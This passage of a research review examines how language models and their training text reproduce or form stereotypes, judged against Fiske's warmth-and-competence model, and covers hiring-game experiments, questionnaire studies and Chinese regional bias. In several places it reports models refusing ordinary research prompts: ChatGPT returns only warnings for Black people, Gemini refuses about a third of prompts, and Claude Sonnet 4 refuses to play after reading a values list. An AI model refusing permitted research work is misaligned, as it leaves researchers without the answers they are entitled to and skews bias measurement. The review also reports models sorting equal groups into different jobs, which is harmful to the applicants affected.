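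The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes of African American Language or its speakers. However, they agreed on this question no more than chance would predict, so the percentage is weak evidence of how common such texts are. They agreed much more on whether the writer was a native speaker.

### Stereotypes in one or two centuries of books

Researchers can train separate embeddings on text from each decade to see how associations change. Stanford News (2018) describes a project that did this for American text from 1900 onward, looking for occupations and adjectives associated with women and with ethnic groups. Descriptions of women changed markedly during the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s. *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022) extends the period back to 1800 using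 850 billion words from Google Books, and covers 14 groups, including Irish, old and poor people.

In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans studied class in a century of books. They used the difference between words such as "rich" and "poor" to define a direction in the embeddings, then measured how far other words lay along it. They also checked the associations against surveys, which is valuable because an embedding alone cannot show that anyone shares them.

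A later project covered 72 groups between 1900 and 2015, using books, the *New York Times* and web text. For each decade, the researchers found the ten traits closest to each group from a list of about 600, then scored those traits for positivity, warmth and competence. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Have Social Stereotypes Changed over the Last Century?* (2023), the traits changed considerably but the scores changed much less. For example, Tessa Charlesworth, who led the project, says the stereotype of Black Americans went from "lazy" in the 1900s to "helpless" in the 1990s, both of which imply incompetence.

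This fits Fiske's theory, since a group whose status stays low should continue to seem incompetent whatever words people use. But part of the contrast comes from the method, because replacing "lazy" with "idle" changes the list of traits but hardly affects its average score. The scores would therefore be steadier than the words even if stereotypes were changing at a moderate rate.

Stereotypes about bodies, such as those about fat or disabled people, changed less than stereotypes about race, age or sexuality. The researchers suspect this is because sources agreed more closely about bodies, so little challenged the usual view. Stereotypes also changed more for groups that writers mentioned more often. If the same applies to web text, filters that remove mentions of a small group could help preserve old stereotypes of it, although nobody has shown this.

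Historical embeddings also have limits. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* uses an established list of 93 stigmatized groups but merges some of them, such as people with current symptoms of bipolar disorder and people with past symptoms, because single words could not tell them apart. And no analysis of old books can recover the views of people whom publishers ignored.

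### Status and competition in training text

Few studies test Fiske's predictions directly on the text used to train language models. Görge and colleagues observe that researchers have studied stereotypes less in training data than in models' output. This is partly because researchers often lack access to the data. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that developers now tend not to release details of their filtering, and many do not release the data. The corpora that outsiders can examine may therefore differ from the training data of the most widely used models.

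The comparison of rich and poor people comes closest to testing the status prediction, and its competence result is in the predicted direction. But it covers only two levels of one kind of status, and its competence scores may reflect pleasantness instead. None of the corpus studies measured how competitive people think each group is, so they don't test the prediction about warmth.

A proper test would take a few dozen groups that people had already rated for status and competition, and measure how warm and competent each group appears in an open corpus such as C4. It would have to measure warmth separately from pleasantness, ideally by rating whole sentences instead of single words. Elderly people and rich people would be the most informative groups. Fiske's model predicts that elderly people will appear warm but incompetent and rich people competent but cold, while a general preference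 for powerful groups would make rich people look better on both traits.

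## Whether models copy stereotypes or form their own

When a model shares a stereotype with the web text it was trained on, such as that older people are kind but slow, copying is probably the explanation in most cases. The resemblance alone does not prove copying, because models can also become biased about invented groups that no corpus describes, by drawing conclusions from a few early results.

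### Why resemblance does not prove copying

Hu and colleagues compared "We are" and "They are" sentences from 56 models with sentences that began the same way in four corpora of web text. In the corpora, the odds of a sentence being positive were 68% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of it being negative were 69% higher for "they" than for "we". In the models' sentences, the figures were 93% and 115%. For most models, the researchers could not distinguish the size of the bias from the corpus average.

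This match could have causes other than copying. The same software classified the models' sentences and the web sentences as positive or negative, so if it tended to misclassify sentences about "them", both sets would look biased. Some of the models had also been through post-training, and the people who rank answers at that stage may hold the same stereotypes as the people who write web pages.

Even if a model did learn a stereotype from its corpus, we can't tell from the match which pages it learned from. It could have learned to associate older people with warmth and incompetence from thousands of stories about sweet, confused grandparents, or from psychology articles reporting that people hold this stereotype. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" in models' responses. Many training corpora may well include Fiske's papers.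 If so, a test that uses her groups and trait words would partly measure what a model learned about her theory.

### Changing the training data

A better test is to change the training text, keep everything else the same and see whether the model changes. Training large models from scratch is very expensive, so Hu and colleagues fine-tuned 12 small existing models, which means they trained them further on a smaller body of text, in this case Twitter posts by US Republicans or Democrats.

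Before fine-tuning, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher for "we" than for "they", and the odds of a negative sentence were 82% higher for "they" than for "we". After fine-tuning, these differences grew to 361% and 550%. One model trained on Republican posts completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America".

Four of the 12 models, the BLOOMZ family, had shown no significant hostility towards "them" beforehand. They also showed it afterwards, so the posts seem to have introduced a bias in these models rather than only strengthening one.

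The researchers then fine-tuned the smallest model, a version of GPT-2, on edited versions of the posts. Removing half of the sentences that praised "us" or attacked "them" barely reduced the biases. Removing all the sentences of one kind reduced them more, and removing all of both kinds brought them down to about their original level or lower. A filter that misses half of the hostile sentences in a corpus may therefore do little to reduce these biases.

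This is good evidence that text can cause a bias, because only the posts differed between runs. A comparison with the same number of sentences removed at random would have made it stronger, since the edited versions were shorter as well as less partisan. Fine-tuning may also exaggerate the effect, because the model is trained on the posts last and in concentrated form, whereas they would make up a tiny part of an ordinary training corpus.

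The experiment is less informative about Fiske's theory because it measured whether sentences were favorable, not whether they portrayed a group as warm or competent. Also, Republicans and Democrats are rivals rather than a dominant and a subordinate group.

### Stereotypes inside the model

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in the calculations that produce a model's answer. They studied three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters each, using questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish about age, disability, gender, appearance, class and sexual orientation.

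In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab on a phone, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. Without more information, the right answer is that nobody can tell, but Llama-3.1-8B chose the grandfather in every language except Turkish. When the researchers added that the grandson was struggling with the app, the model still chose the grandfather in Dutch. This looks like stereotyping by default, though a single question can only illustrate the idea.

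A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from one layer's numbers whether a passage ended with the correct answer or the stereotyped one. The classifier worked best on the middle layers of the Llama model and on somewhat later layers in the other two, scoring between 0.85 and 0.90, where guessing would score about 0.5. But the last layers had the most influence on the answer, and they came later by 36% to 53% of the model's depth. Finding a stereotype in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer determines the answer, just as finding one in a corpus is poor evidence that the corpus caused the model's stereotype.

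To test for causes, Tumurchuluun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's numbers down into many "features", each active for certain kinds of text. They selected features that responded differently to a stereotyped answer ("grandfather") and the alternative ("grandson"). In one set, 139 of the selected features had descriptions, and 123 of those descriptions concerned the right social category, such as old age. The researchers then switched off (ablated) one feature at a time and measured stereotyping on a different set of questions.

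Switching a feature off in Llama reduced bias 62.5% of the time with one set of features, but only 43.4% of the time with another. Switching off features linked to disability increased bias in Llama, using the first set, but reduced it in Gemma, a Google model. A feature that becomes active when a model stereotypes someone may therefore be reducing the stereotyping.

Between 6% and 18% of the features had similar effects across languages, but none had similar effects across social categories. The models may have learned many separate associations rather than a general bias against subordinate groups. That would fit copying stereotypes better than forming them through a single process like the one Fiske describes in powerful people. However, the researchers selected each feature for its response to one category, which made general features harder to find. Their measure would also count a feature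 as inconsistent if its effects were noise.

Ablation shows whether a feature affects a model's answers, but not which text the feature came from. The fine-tuning experiment links text to output without examining what changed inside the model. Nobody in either project traced a stereotype from particular documents, through the model, to a particular answer.

### How people come to believe that equal groups differ

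The tests of models on invented groups grew out of the work of Bai and colleagues on how trial and error can mislead people.

They began with a simulated decision-maker who wants as many good results as possible. It estimates each group's success rate from its own experience:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (people tried + 2)

The estimate for an untried group is therefore one half. The decision-maker draws a random success rate for each group from the range that fits the results so far, then chooses the group with the higher draw. An untried group sometimes wins even when its estimate is lower, because its range is wide. This method, Thompson sampling, is a standard way to balance trying new options against repeating what has worked.

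Suppose Maria uses it to hire delivery drivers from two towns, Easton and Weston. Unknown to her, 90% of applicants from each town would do the job well. One possible sequence is:

| Results so far | Estimate for Easton | Estimate for Weston | Chance that the next hire is from Weston |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Easton: 1 success | 0.67 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Easton: 2 successes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 25% |
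| Easton: 9 successes, 1 failure | 0.83 | 0.50 | 17% |
| The same, plus 1 failure from Weston | 0.83 | 0.33 | 4% |

Maria now thinks that people from Easton are more than twice as likely to succeed as people from Weston. If her first driver from Weston had done well, her estimate for the town would be 0.67 and she would have a 30% chance of hiring another. Because that hire happened to go badly, she is unlikely to hire more people from Weston and learn that her estimate is wrong.

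She also has no reason to suspect a mistake, since about nine in ten of her drivers from Easton do well. People in Weston lose their chance of a job because of her false belief, which does her almost no harm.

Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in people. In their first experiment, participants spent 40 rounds choosing business partners from four invented groups. Every member of each group had a 90% chance of earning the participant a point. On average, participants chose their favorite group 22 times and their least favorite 5 times. They then estimated that the four groups would help them 86, 67, 57 and 42 times out of 100. Other participants, who met partners at random, gave estimates of 93, 88, 83 and 76. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers ranked the groups separately for each participant, but it was much wider among those who had chosen their own partners.

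In a second experiment, with 2,005 people, some participants watched a replay of someone else's choices and results. Their estimates differed slightly more between groups than those of people who had made their own choices. An uneven set of experiences therefore seems to matter more than the feeling of being in control.

One person's arbitrary habit can therefore also become a stereotype that others hold. For example, a model trained on a company's hiring records might copy a belief that began with a manager's first few hires.

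### From better and worse to warm and competent

The first game had only one kind of task, so a group could only seem better or worse overall. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske asked participants to fill 20 jobs. Some jobs called for both warmth and competence (doctor), some mainly for competence (lawyer), some mainly for warmth (childcare aide) and some for little of either (janitor). Applicants from all four invented groups had a 90% chance of success at every job.

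Participants generalized from one job to similar ones. After finding that members of a group made good custodians, they might hire others from it as cashiers and dishwashers. One participant gave the Wekis mostly low-status jobs that required trust, and came to rate them as warm but incompetent. Americans hold the same stereotype of elderly people, but this participant formed it from chance outcomes.

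The study therefore shows that a mixed stereotype can form without any wish to justify a hierarchy. It provides less evidence about why people think in terms of warmth and competence, because the researchers picked jobs that differed on those dimensions and asked participants to rate the groups on the same dimensions.

### The hiring game with language models

Wu and colleagues gave the same game to 16 language models, each acting as a hiring consultant in a fictional town. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw a vacancy and four applicants, one from each invented group, then chose an applicant and learned whether that person had succeeded. Most models played 30 games answering directly and 30 writing out their reasoning first.

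To measure how far a model sorted groups into different types of job, the researchers calculated a stratification index. For each group, they took the share of its hires in each of the four types of job (p₁ to p₄) and calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the hires are spread:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups, averaged over all the games. If each group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, the entropy is 2 and the index is 0. If each group works in only one type, the entropy is 0 and the index is 2.

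| Who assigned the jobs | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the most advanced models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because about ten hires per group will rarely be spread evenly. A group would score about 1.39 if 90% of its hires were in one type of job and the rest were divided equally among the others. It would score about 0.84, the human score, if that share were about 76%.

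Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than older and smaller ones in every family tested. Models with better scores on BBQ, a widely used test of stereotyping in single questions, also tended to sort groups more. A developer who relied on BBQ could therefore choose the model that would treat applicants least equally over a series of decisions.

Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw stronger conclusions from past results. The scores of two Claude models support this. The older Claude 3 Haiku's index was about the level of random assignment, while Claude Sonnet 4's was more than eight times as high. Haiku may have seemed fair only because it made little use of results from earlier rounds. All the models date from 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued.

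In another version, the groups really did differ. Each was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 rounds, two models identified the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it seems, because even a recruiter who tried every group equally would see only two or three members of each group in each type of job, too few to tell 90% from 75%.

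These experiments mostly measured which jobs the models gave each group, not what the models would say about the groups. In people, that would be closer to discrimination than to stereotyping. The bias also exists only in the record of the game, because playing does not change the model's weights. It would disappear in a new conversation unless the model had access to its earlier decisions, as many AI agents do.

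### Were the models' biases really new?

A model might still have associated the invented groups' names with something in its training data. If so, it should have given each group the same jobs in every game. To test this, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs changed from one game to the next, on a scale where 0 means no change. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so the groups' jobs varied about as much between the models' games as between human participants.

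The researchers also asked five models to fill single vacancies with no earlier results to learn from, and combined 400 of these choices for each model and prompt style. With 400 random choices, the index should be close to 0.02. Every score was below the 0.25 for random assignment, but that figure comes from games with only 40 choices, so it is the wrong comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.234 when answering directly, and its assignments also varied less between games than any other model's (0.30). Some of its very high stratification may therefore come from associations it already had with the names. The evidence that the biases were new is more convincing for models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.036 when answering directly.

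Wu and colleagues also had two models choose between White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants for jobs that people stereotypically associate with each group, such as surgeon, janitor, nanny and programmer. The models sorted these real groups about as strongly as the invented ones, but the variation between games fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. They gave the same groups similar jobs each time, as they would if they were copying stereotypes. The same model can therefore copy existing stereotypes and also form new biases about groups that have none.

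### What reduced the sorting

If models sort groups because they stop exploring too soon, giving them a reason to explore should help. Wu and colleagues added a bonus to the points for a successful hire:

bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires from that group for that type of job)

The first hire from a group for a type of job earned a bonus of one point, the same as a success. The second earned half a point, and the tenth earned a tenth of a point. With this bonus, all the models except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random assignment would.

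Three appeals to fairness each sometimes reduced the sorting, but much less than the bonus did. The researchers asked models to "try to be fair", listed equality among the values they should hold, or described the town as one that valued diversity. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play after reading the list of values.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes models' choices more random, significantly reduced sorting in only one of the four models tested. Having models reason before choosing usually reduced it a little. Cutting everyone's chance of success from 90% to 10% reduced it more, probably because early successes became rare and the models had to keep looking. Even then, most models sorted groups more than random assignment did.

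The models also relied less on ethnic group when they had other facts about the applicants, especially relevant ones. In a version about finding cities for refugees, giving their age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while giving their hair color and the shape of their tattoos lowered it by 0.42.

The bonus rewards a model for spreading its hires whether or not it has learned that the groups are equal. The even results therefore show that the model followed the incentive, but it may still have held false beliefs about the groups. In an experiment with 807 people, Bai and colleagues found that a similar bonus made participants' hiring more varied but had a weaker effect on their beliefs about the groups. Wu and colleagues point out that when groups really are suited to different jobs, the bonus lowers the number of successful hires.

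### How far this resembles Fiske's powerful person

The recruiter in the hiring game resembles Fiske's inattentive manager in some ways. Both decide what happens to other people, and neither gains much by learning more about those they overlook, in the recruiter's case because any of the four applicants will probably be good enough.

But the manager ignores information he has about his assistant, whereas the recruiter never gets the information. In the game, models and people seem to give too much attention to a few results. A remedy such as making the manager justify his decisions might get him to read an applicant's file more carefully, but that would not tell the recruiter how people from an untried group would have performed.

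The game also seems to conflict with Fiske's claim that people stereotype less when they depend on the other person. Participants formed stereotypes even though they earned more when the people they hired succeeded. However, Fiske's claim assumes that people can learn something about the individual, and the game gave participants only the name of a group. The refugee version fits her theory better because it gave further details, such as age and education, although these are also categories.

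People who only watched a replay also formed this kind of false belief, so power is not necessary for it. Power could still make the belief more common, because powerful people have more freedom to avoid others. After one bad experience with an older employee, a manager can give the next project to someone younger. But an employee who has a bad meeting with her manager has to go back the next day, and will probably learn more about him.

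The biggest difference is that in the stereotype content model, a group's existing status determines how competent it seems, while in the game, the groups start out equal and luck decides which one gets the janitors' jobs. A thousand recruiters working separately would therefore produce many different hierarchies. Luck could explain how a stereotype begins, but not why people in so many countries agree that older people are kind and incapable. That agreement could come from similar social conditions, as Fiske proposes, or from people and models learning the stereotype from one another.

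## Which traits language models assign to which groups

The simplest way to test whether language models share people's stereotypes is to give them Fiske's questionnaire. Before chatbots, models could not answer questions, so researchers had to infer stereotypes from the words the models predicted.

### Early tests

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models that fill in a missing word. They gave the models sentences such as "That [group] is ___" and tested several ways of scoring the result. One compared the probability of a trait when the sentence named the group with its probability when the group was also blank:

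score = log [ P(trait | group named) / P(trait | group blank) ]

If a model gives "wealthy" a probability of 0.002 for doctors and 0.001 when the group is left blank, the score is log 2, or about 0.69, which counts as a link between doctors and wealth. Another method, which worked slightly better, calculated how much the model's last layer would have to change for the trait to become its top prediction.

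The traits were 16 pairs from the ABC model, such as "powerless" and "powerful", and 133 people in the United States rated 25 groups on them. The best combination of model and method had a rank correlation of 0.199 with people's ratings. Given two ratings, it agreed with people on which was higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This agreement is weak, although Cao and colleagues call it moderate.

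Chatbots did better in *STEREOMAP* (2023), in which Jeoung, Ge and Diesner put questions from Fiske's survey to Google's Bard and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, and averaged ten rounds of answers. They then sorted the groups into five clusters by the method Fiske and her colleagues had used. For all three models, elderly people fell into a cluster rated higher for warmth than for competence. In GPT-3.5, for example, that cluster averaged 3.73 for warmth and 3.03 for competence.

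Bard's "competent but cold" cluster contained the same six groups as Fiske's, including Asians, Jews and rich people. The gap between the two traits was wider in Bard's ratings, which averaged 3.97 for competence and 2.36 for warmth, compared with 4.29 and 3.23 among Fiske's participants. Bard may have matched all six groups because it had learned the results of the 2002 study itself.

The models matched people less closely on the emotions and behavior that the theory predicts from traits than on the traits themselves. In the American telephone survey behind the BIAS map, people tended to help the groups they pitied (a correlation of .51). In the three chatbots, the correlations between pity and active help were −.04, −.07 and .24.

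### Traits other than warmth and competence

A questionnaire about warmth and competence cannot measure how much of a stereotype concerns other things. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) therefore asked each model for 50 single words that most people in American society would think describe a group. They used 1,366 terms for 87 social categories, including nurses, atheists and welfare recipients. The models were ChatGPT 3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and a version of Llama 3 without post-training.

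Nicolas and Caliskan used dictionaries to sort the answers into 14 dimensions. Four of these make up warmth (morality and sociability) and competence (ability and assertiveness). The rest include status, beliefs, health, emotion, appearance and deviance (how unusual a group seems). The 14 dimensions covered 88% to 94% of the answers. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% in ChatGPT and Mixtral and 63% in Llama 3.

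Fiske's two dimensions, warmth and competence, were the most common content in all three models, as they are in people, but scores on these dimensions alone would miss a good deal of other content. For example, ChatGPT's words for heterosexual people were often about being "normal" or "average", as one might expect for a group treated as the default, and its words for poor people were often about emotions.

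The models' stereotypes were about much the same things as people's. The correlations between each dimension's share of the models' answers and its share of people's answers were all above .93. The models matched people much less closely in how favorable their answers were. On a scale from −1 to 1, ChatGPT's answers averaged .19 and Mixtral's .26, while Llama 3's averaged −.03, which is closer to what people write. Post-training is a plausible reason for the difference, but Llama 3 also differs from the other two in its training text and design, so the comparison can't show which of these is responsible.

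Nor did the friendlier tone put groups on an equal footing. ChatGPT still described poor people more negatively than rich people on most dimensions.

### Nurses, doctors and what a stereotype is mainly about

Americans rate both nurses and doctors high on warmth and competence when they use numerical scales, but when they list whatever comes to mind, they mostly write words about warmth for nurses and words about competence for doctors. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, use this contrast to separate two properties of a stereotype. Direction is how high or low a group stands on a dimension such as warmth, from −1 to 1. Representativeness is the share of the stereotype that concerns that dimension, from 0 to 1.

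Suppose a model lists ten words for nurses. Six are about warmth, such as "caring", two are about competence, such as "skilled", and all eight are favorable. The direction is 1 for both dimensions, but the representativeness is 0.6 for warmth and 0.2 for competence. If the model's list for doctors has six favorable words about competence and two about warmth, a test of direction will find no difference between the two jobs, even though the lists describe nurses mainly as kind and doctors mainly as clever.

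Nicolas and Caliskan found that direction (how favorable the words about a trait were) and representativeness (what share of the words concerned that trait) were largely separate in ChatGPT. Direction accounted for about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence. For example, ChatGPT's words about the competence of blue-collar and white-collar workers were about equally favorable, but it produced many more of them for white-collar workers. When the researchers used surnames instead of group names, direction for competence was similar for Hispanic and White surnames (.93 and .88), but competence made up 31% of the words for Hispanic surnames and 43% for White ones. A developer who checked only whether the model called Hispanic people incompetent would have missed this difference.

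The same distinction separates groups that look alike in Fiske's surveys. ChatGPT described unemployed people and welfare recipients as similarly cold, but coldness made up more of the stereotype of welfare recipients. This would fit the idea that people resent welfare recipients for taking resources, though the study did not measure competition.

ChatGPT's answers correlated moderately with people's, at .50 for the direction of competence and .35 for the direction of warmth. But ChatGPT returned only warnings for the terms for Black people, so the researchers had to leave that category out of the ChatGPT analysis, which is a large gap in a study of American stereotypes.

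### Sexual and gender minorities

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, compared models' answers to questions about a group with the stories the models generate about it. They surveyed 97 people and tested GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2 in August 2024. The seven groups were women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals.

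Respondents answered three kinds of direct question about society's views. They gave ratings from 1 to 5, chose the most fitting word from a list, and supplied keywords of their own. In the ratings, people saw women as the warmest group and men as the most competent. They rated nonbinary people lowest overall and heterosexuals fairly high on both dimensions, with gay men, lesbians and bisexuals in between. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 put the groups in much the same relative positions, but Gemini tended to rate a group as either warm or competent, not both.

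The models' scores were also kinder, mostly between 3 and 4, while people's ran from 2 to 4. The keywords show this best. These are the three most frequent for some of the groups:

| Group | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave | inclusive, diverse, empathetic | fluid, creative, brave |
| Bisexuals | confused, kind, insecure | fluid, diverse, inclusive | open-minded, fluid, confused |
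| Heterosexuals | normal, strong, natural | traditional, conservative, trustworthy | traditional, normal, stable |

Part of the difference in the second task arose because people and models chose from different lists of words. People could choose negative words such as "cold", but Ostrow and Lopez left these off the models' list because the models generally refused to use them.

For the writing test, the researchers used five prompts, such as a request for a story about a bisexual character, and collected 50 texts for each group. They extracted the nouns, verbs and adjectives and measured how close each was in meaning to warmth or competence. How the groups compared on competence roughly matched the survey, but the pattern for warmth was less clear. For most groups, the models used more words related to warmth than to competence.

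Ostrow and Lopez learned more from reading the texts than from the scores. One nonbinary character "often felt misunderstood". In another story, villagers condemned a bisexual character as a deviant. Words about struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice", were common in texts about nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians. So a model that answers a direct question with "inclusive" and "diverse" may still make hardship the main fact of a character's life. Hardship fits neither of Fiske's dimensions, warmth and competence, which helps explain why the scores did not capture it. The method also worked word by word, a limitation that Ayesh and colleagues find in most computational work on these dimensions.

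All three models are now old, and four-fifths of the participants were 35 or younger, so the exact ratings matter less than the gap between answers and stories. Ostrow and Lopez predicted that newer models would give similar results, but they did not test any.

### Thirty-four regions of China

The most recent large test covers regional groups, which Fiske's American surveys mostly ignored. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six models, in Chinese, for their "default impression" of the residents of each of China's 34 provincial-level regions, rated from 1 to 5 on one trait at a time. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Four of the traits concerned warmth (friendliness, sociability, trustworthiness and caring) and four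 concerned competence (capability, intelligence, diligence and ambition).

The models gave plainly different scores to different regions. These are averages of DeepSeek's ratings for four of them:

| Region | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 2.63 | 4.38 |
| Tibet | 3.88 | 2.13 |
| Shandong | 4.38 | 4.00 |
| Ningxia | 3.25 | 2.75 |

The models described Tibetans much as respondents in Fiske's surveys described elderly people, and people from Shanghai much as respondents described the rich. Although three of the six models came from Chinese developers and three from American ones, their results were similar, with average correlations of .88 for competence and .76 for warmth.

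Warmth and competence correlated negatively in all six models. The correlations ranged from −.56 in Gemini to −.16 in GPT-5.4, and only GPT-5.4's was not statistically significant. Di and colleagues call this pattern human-like because many stereotypes are mixed in Fiske's theory.

That conclusion goes too far, because groups that people rated as more competent also tended to be rated as warmer, both across Fiske's national samples and among the 41 groups in the large study of students in mainland China. The negative correlation may come from the choice of groups, since a list of provinces has no equivalent of homeless people, whom respondents rate low on both warmth and competence. Di and colleagues also did not ask any people to rate the regions, so nobody can tell from this study whether the models reproduce Chinese stereotypes, exaggerate them or add others.

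They then tested decisions with nine tasks in which a model had to choose between two people who were identical except for their region. Three tasks concerned education, such as picking a student for an exchange program. In another three, the model chose which person was more likely to have a certain job. In the last three, it chose a romantic partner, a colleague for a project or someone to trust with an important matter. Each model compared every pair of regions in both orders, making 10,098 choices.

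In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, the model always chose the candidate from one region and never chose the candidate from another. Even slight prejudice could produce this result because the tasks did not allow ties. A model that consistently preferred Zhejiang to Gansu by the slightest margin would choose Zhejiang every time. If a model ranked all 34 regions in a fixed order, the standard deviation of their scores would be 0.30 however weak its preferences were, and most of the reported figures were between 0.25 and 0.30. The results show that the models ranked regions consistently, but not how much a region would count if the candidates also differed in their grades or experience.

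Rating regions similarly on traits did not go with treating them similarly in decisions. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished least between regions when rating traits but was one of the two models that distinguished most when making decisions. GLM-5.2 did the opposite.

### Do status and competition predict the traits?

Fiske's theory is about why groups receive certain traits, but most tests on language models examine only which traits they receive. Di and colleagues come closest to testing the theory's claim about status. They compared the models' ratings with economic statistics for the 31 mainland regions and found that competence correlated with a region's gross domestic product (GDP) at .81 on average, and warmth at −.33.

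GDP is a poor measure of status because it depends partly on how many people live in a region. Henan's economy was larger than Beijing's in 2024, although its average income was less than half of Beijing's. Income per person is probably a better guide to how others regard a region's residents, and it correlated with competence at .68. That correlation is strong and in the direction Fiske predicted, but well below the .98 she found for perceived status in the United States.

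Neither figure shows that a model infers ability from wealth. Its training text might just often describe people from Shanghai as capable. The study also did not measure competition, so the negative link between wealth and warmth has no clear explanation. People from richer regions might seem cold because others see them as rivals for jobs and university places, or because those regions contain big cities, whose residents have a reputation for being unfriendly.

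Jeoung and colleagues asked models about both status and competition, using Fiske's questions. But they analyzed only the reasons the models gave for their answers about status, and did not report whether either set of ratings predicted warmth or competence. The status ratings might not have been a sound basis for such a test, since one model, text-davinci-003, rated housewives 5 out of 5 for wealth and 4.9 for status.

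An experiment would be more informative than further correlations. Researchers could describe an invented group to a model, varying whether its members have prestigious or menial jobs and whether they compete with others, then ask the model to rate the group's traits. Barkett assigned status to models, but measured which of them deferred rather than which traits they attributed to each other.

There is fairly good evidence that language models assign groups the traits the theory predicts, at least for competence. The evidence that they do so because of the groups' status is indirect, and there is almost no evidence about the role of competition.

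### How much the wording matters

Cao and colleagues tried many sentence templates on four groups and kept the ones whose results agreed best with people's ratings. The best template was "That [group] is [trait]" for RoBERTa and "All [group] are [trait]" for BERT. The weak correlation they found is therefore close to the highest these models could produce.

Chatbots are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but their ratings can still shift. Jeoung and colleagues found that removing parts of the instructions changed GPT-3.5's average scores little. But when they used a longer list of groups and asked for keywords and reasons before the ratings, Bard no longer rated the cluster containing elderly people significantly higher on warmth than on competence. In the Chinese study, switching the prompts to English lowered GLM-5.2's average competence rating by 0.74 points, but the order of the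 regions stayed much the same in every model. The rankings of groups therefore seem more reliable than the scores.

Refusals can distort a comparison too. Bard almost never answered questions about poor Black people, and Gemini refused about a third of Ostrow and Lopez's prompts until they turned its safety settings off. If a model declines to discuss the most negatively stereotyped groups, an average over the remaining answers will make it look less biased than it is.

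Jeoung's and Cao's teams turned to psychological theory partly because they were dissatisfied with the standard benchmarks for bias. Many of these compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues criticized such benchmarks because it was often unclear what the pairs were supposed to measure and whether they measured it. For example, a model might assign one sentence a higher probability because the group's name is more common, rather than because of prejudice. Crowdworkers had also written many of the sentences without any theory of what makes something a stereotype.

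Fiske's model addresses some of this criticism because it specifies the relevant traits in advance and provides human ratings for comparison. But Friehs and colleagues found that its scales often do not work the same way for different groups of people, and there is no reason to expect them to work better for language models. To check whether this affected their results, Ostrow and Lopez repeated their analysis with only the trait words that had performed well in an earlier validation study, and the results changed little. Broad traits also miss specific stereotypes, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a trait such as "repellent" cannot capture that of the angry Black woman.

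### Knowing a stereotype and applying it

Most of the prompts in these studies tell the model to ignore its "personal beliefs" and report how society views a group. This is like asking a historian to explain that Victorians thought women too emotional to vote, which the historian can do without agreeing. When a chatbot answers that Americans see elderly people as warm and incompetent, it is describing Americans' views correctly, and a model that couldn't do so would be less useful to anyone studying prejudice. Jeoung and colleagues likewise believe that the harm comes from how a model uses its knowledge of stereotypes, not from the knowledge itself.

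Fiske's surveys used the same wording, so the objection applies to them too. With people, however, researchers have other evidence that these shared stereotypes predict discrimination. The wording was also a problem for some of Cao and colleagues' participants, who commented that they did not feel qualified to speak for others.

Nicolas and Caliskan repeated their test of nurses, doctors and the other categories with a prompt that dropped the reference to society and asked for characteristics "that you believe describe" a group. Their conclusions held. They suspect that models may not distinguish much between society's view and a supposedly personal one. But the conclusions they checked were about how direction differs from representativeness, and these could hold even if many individual stereotypes had changed.

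At least one model, Qwen3-30B, changes its answers with the point of view it is told to take. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), it reversed the usual stereotype on five of six attributes, apparently because its answers differed so much when it was told to respond as a speaker of Straattaal, a variety of Dutch. Its answers therefore look more like reports of opinions than an opinion of its own. Other models gave stereotyped ratings overall.

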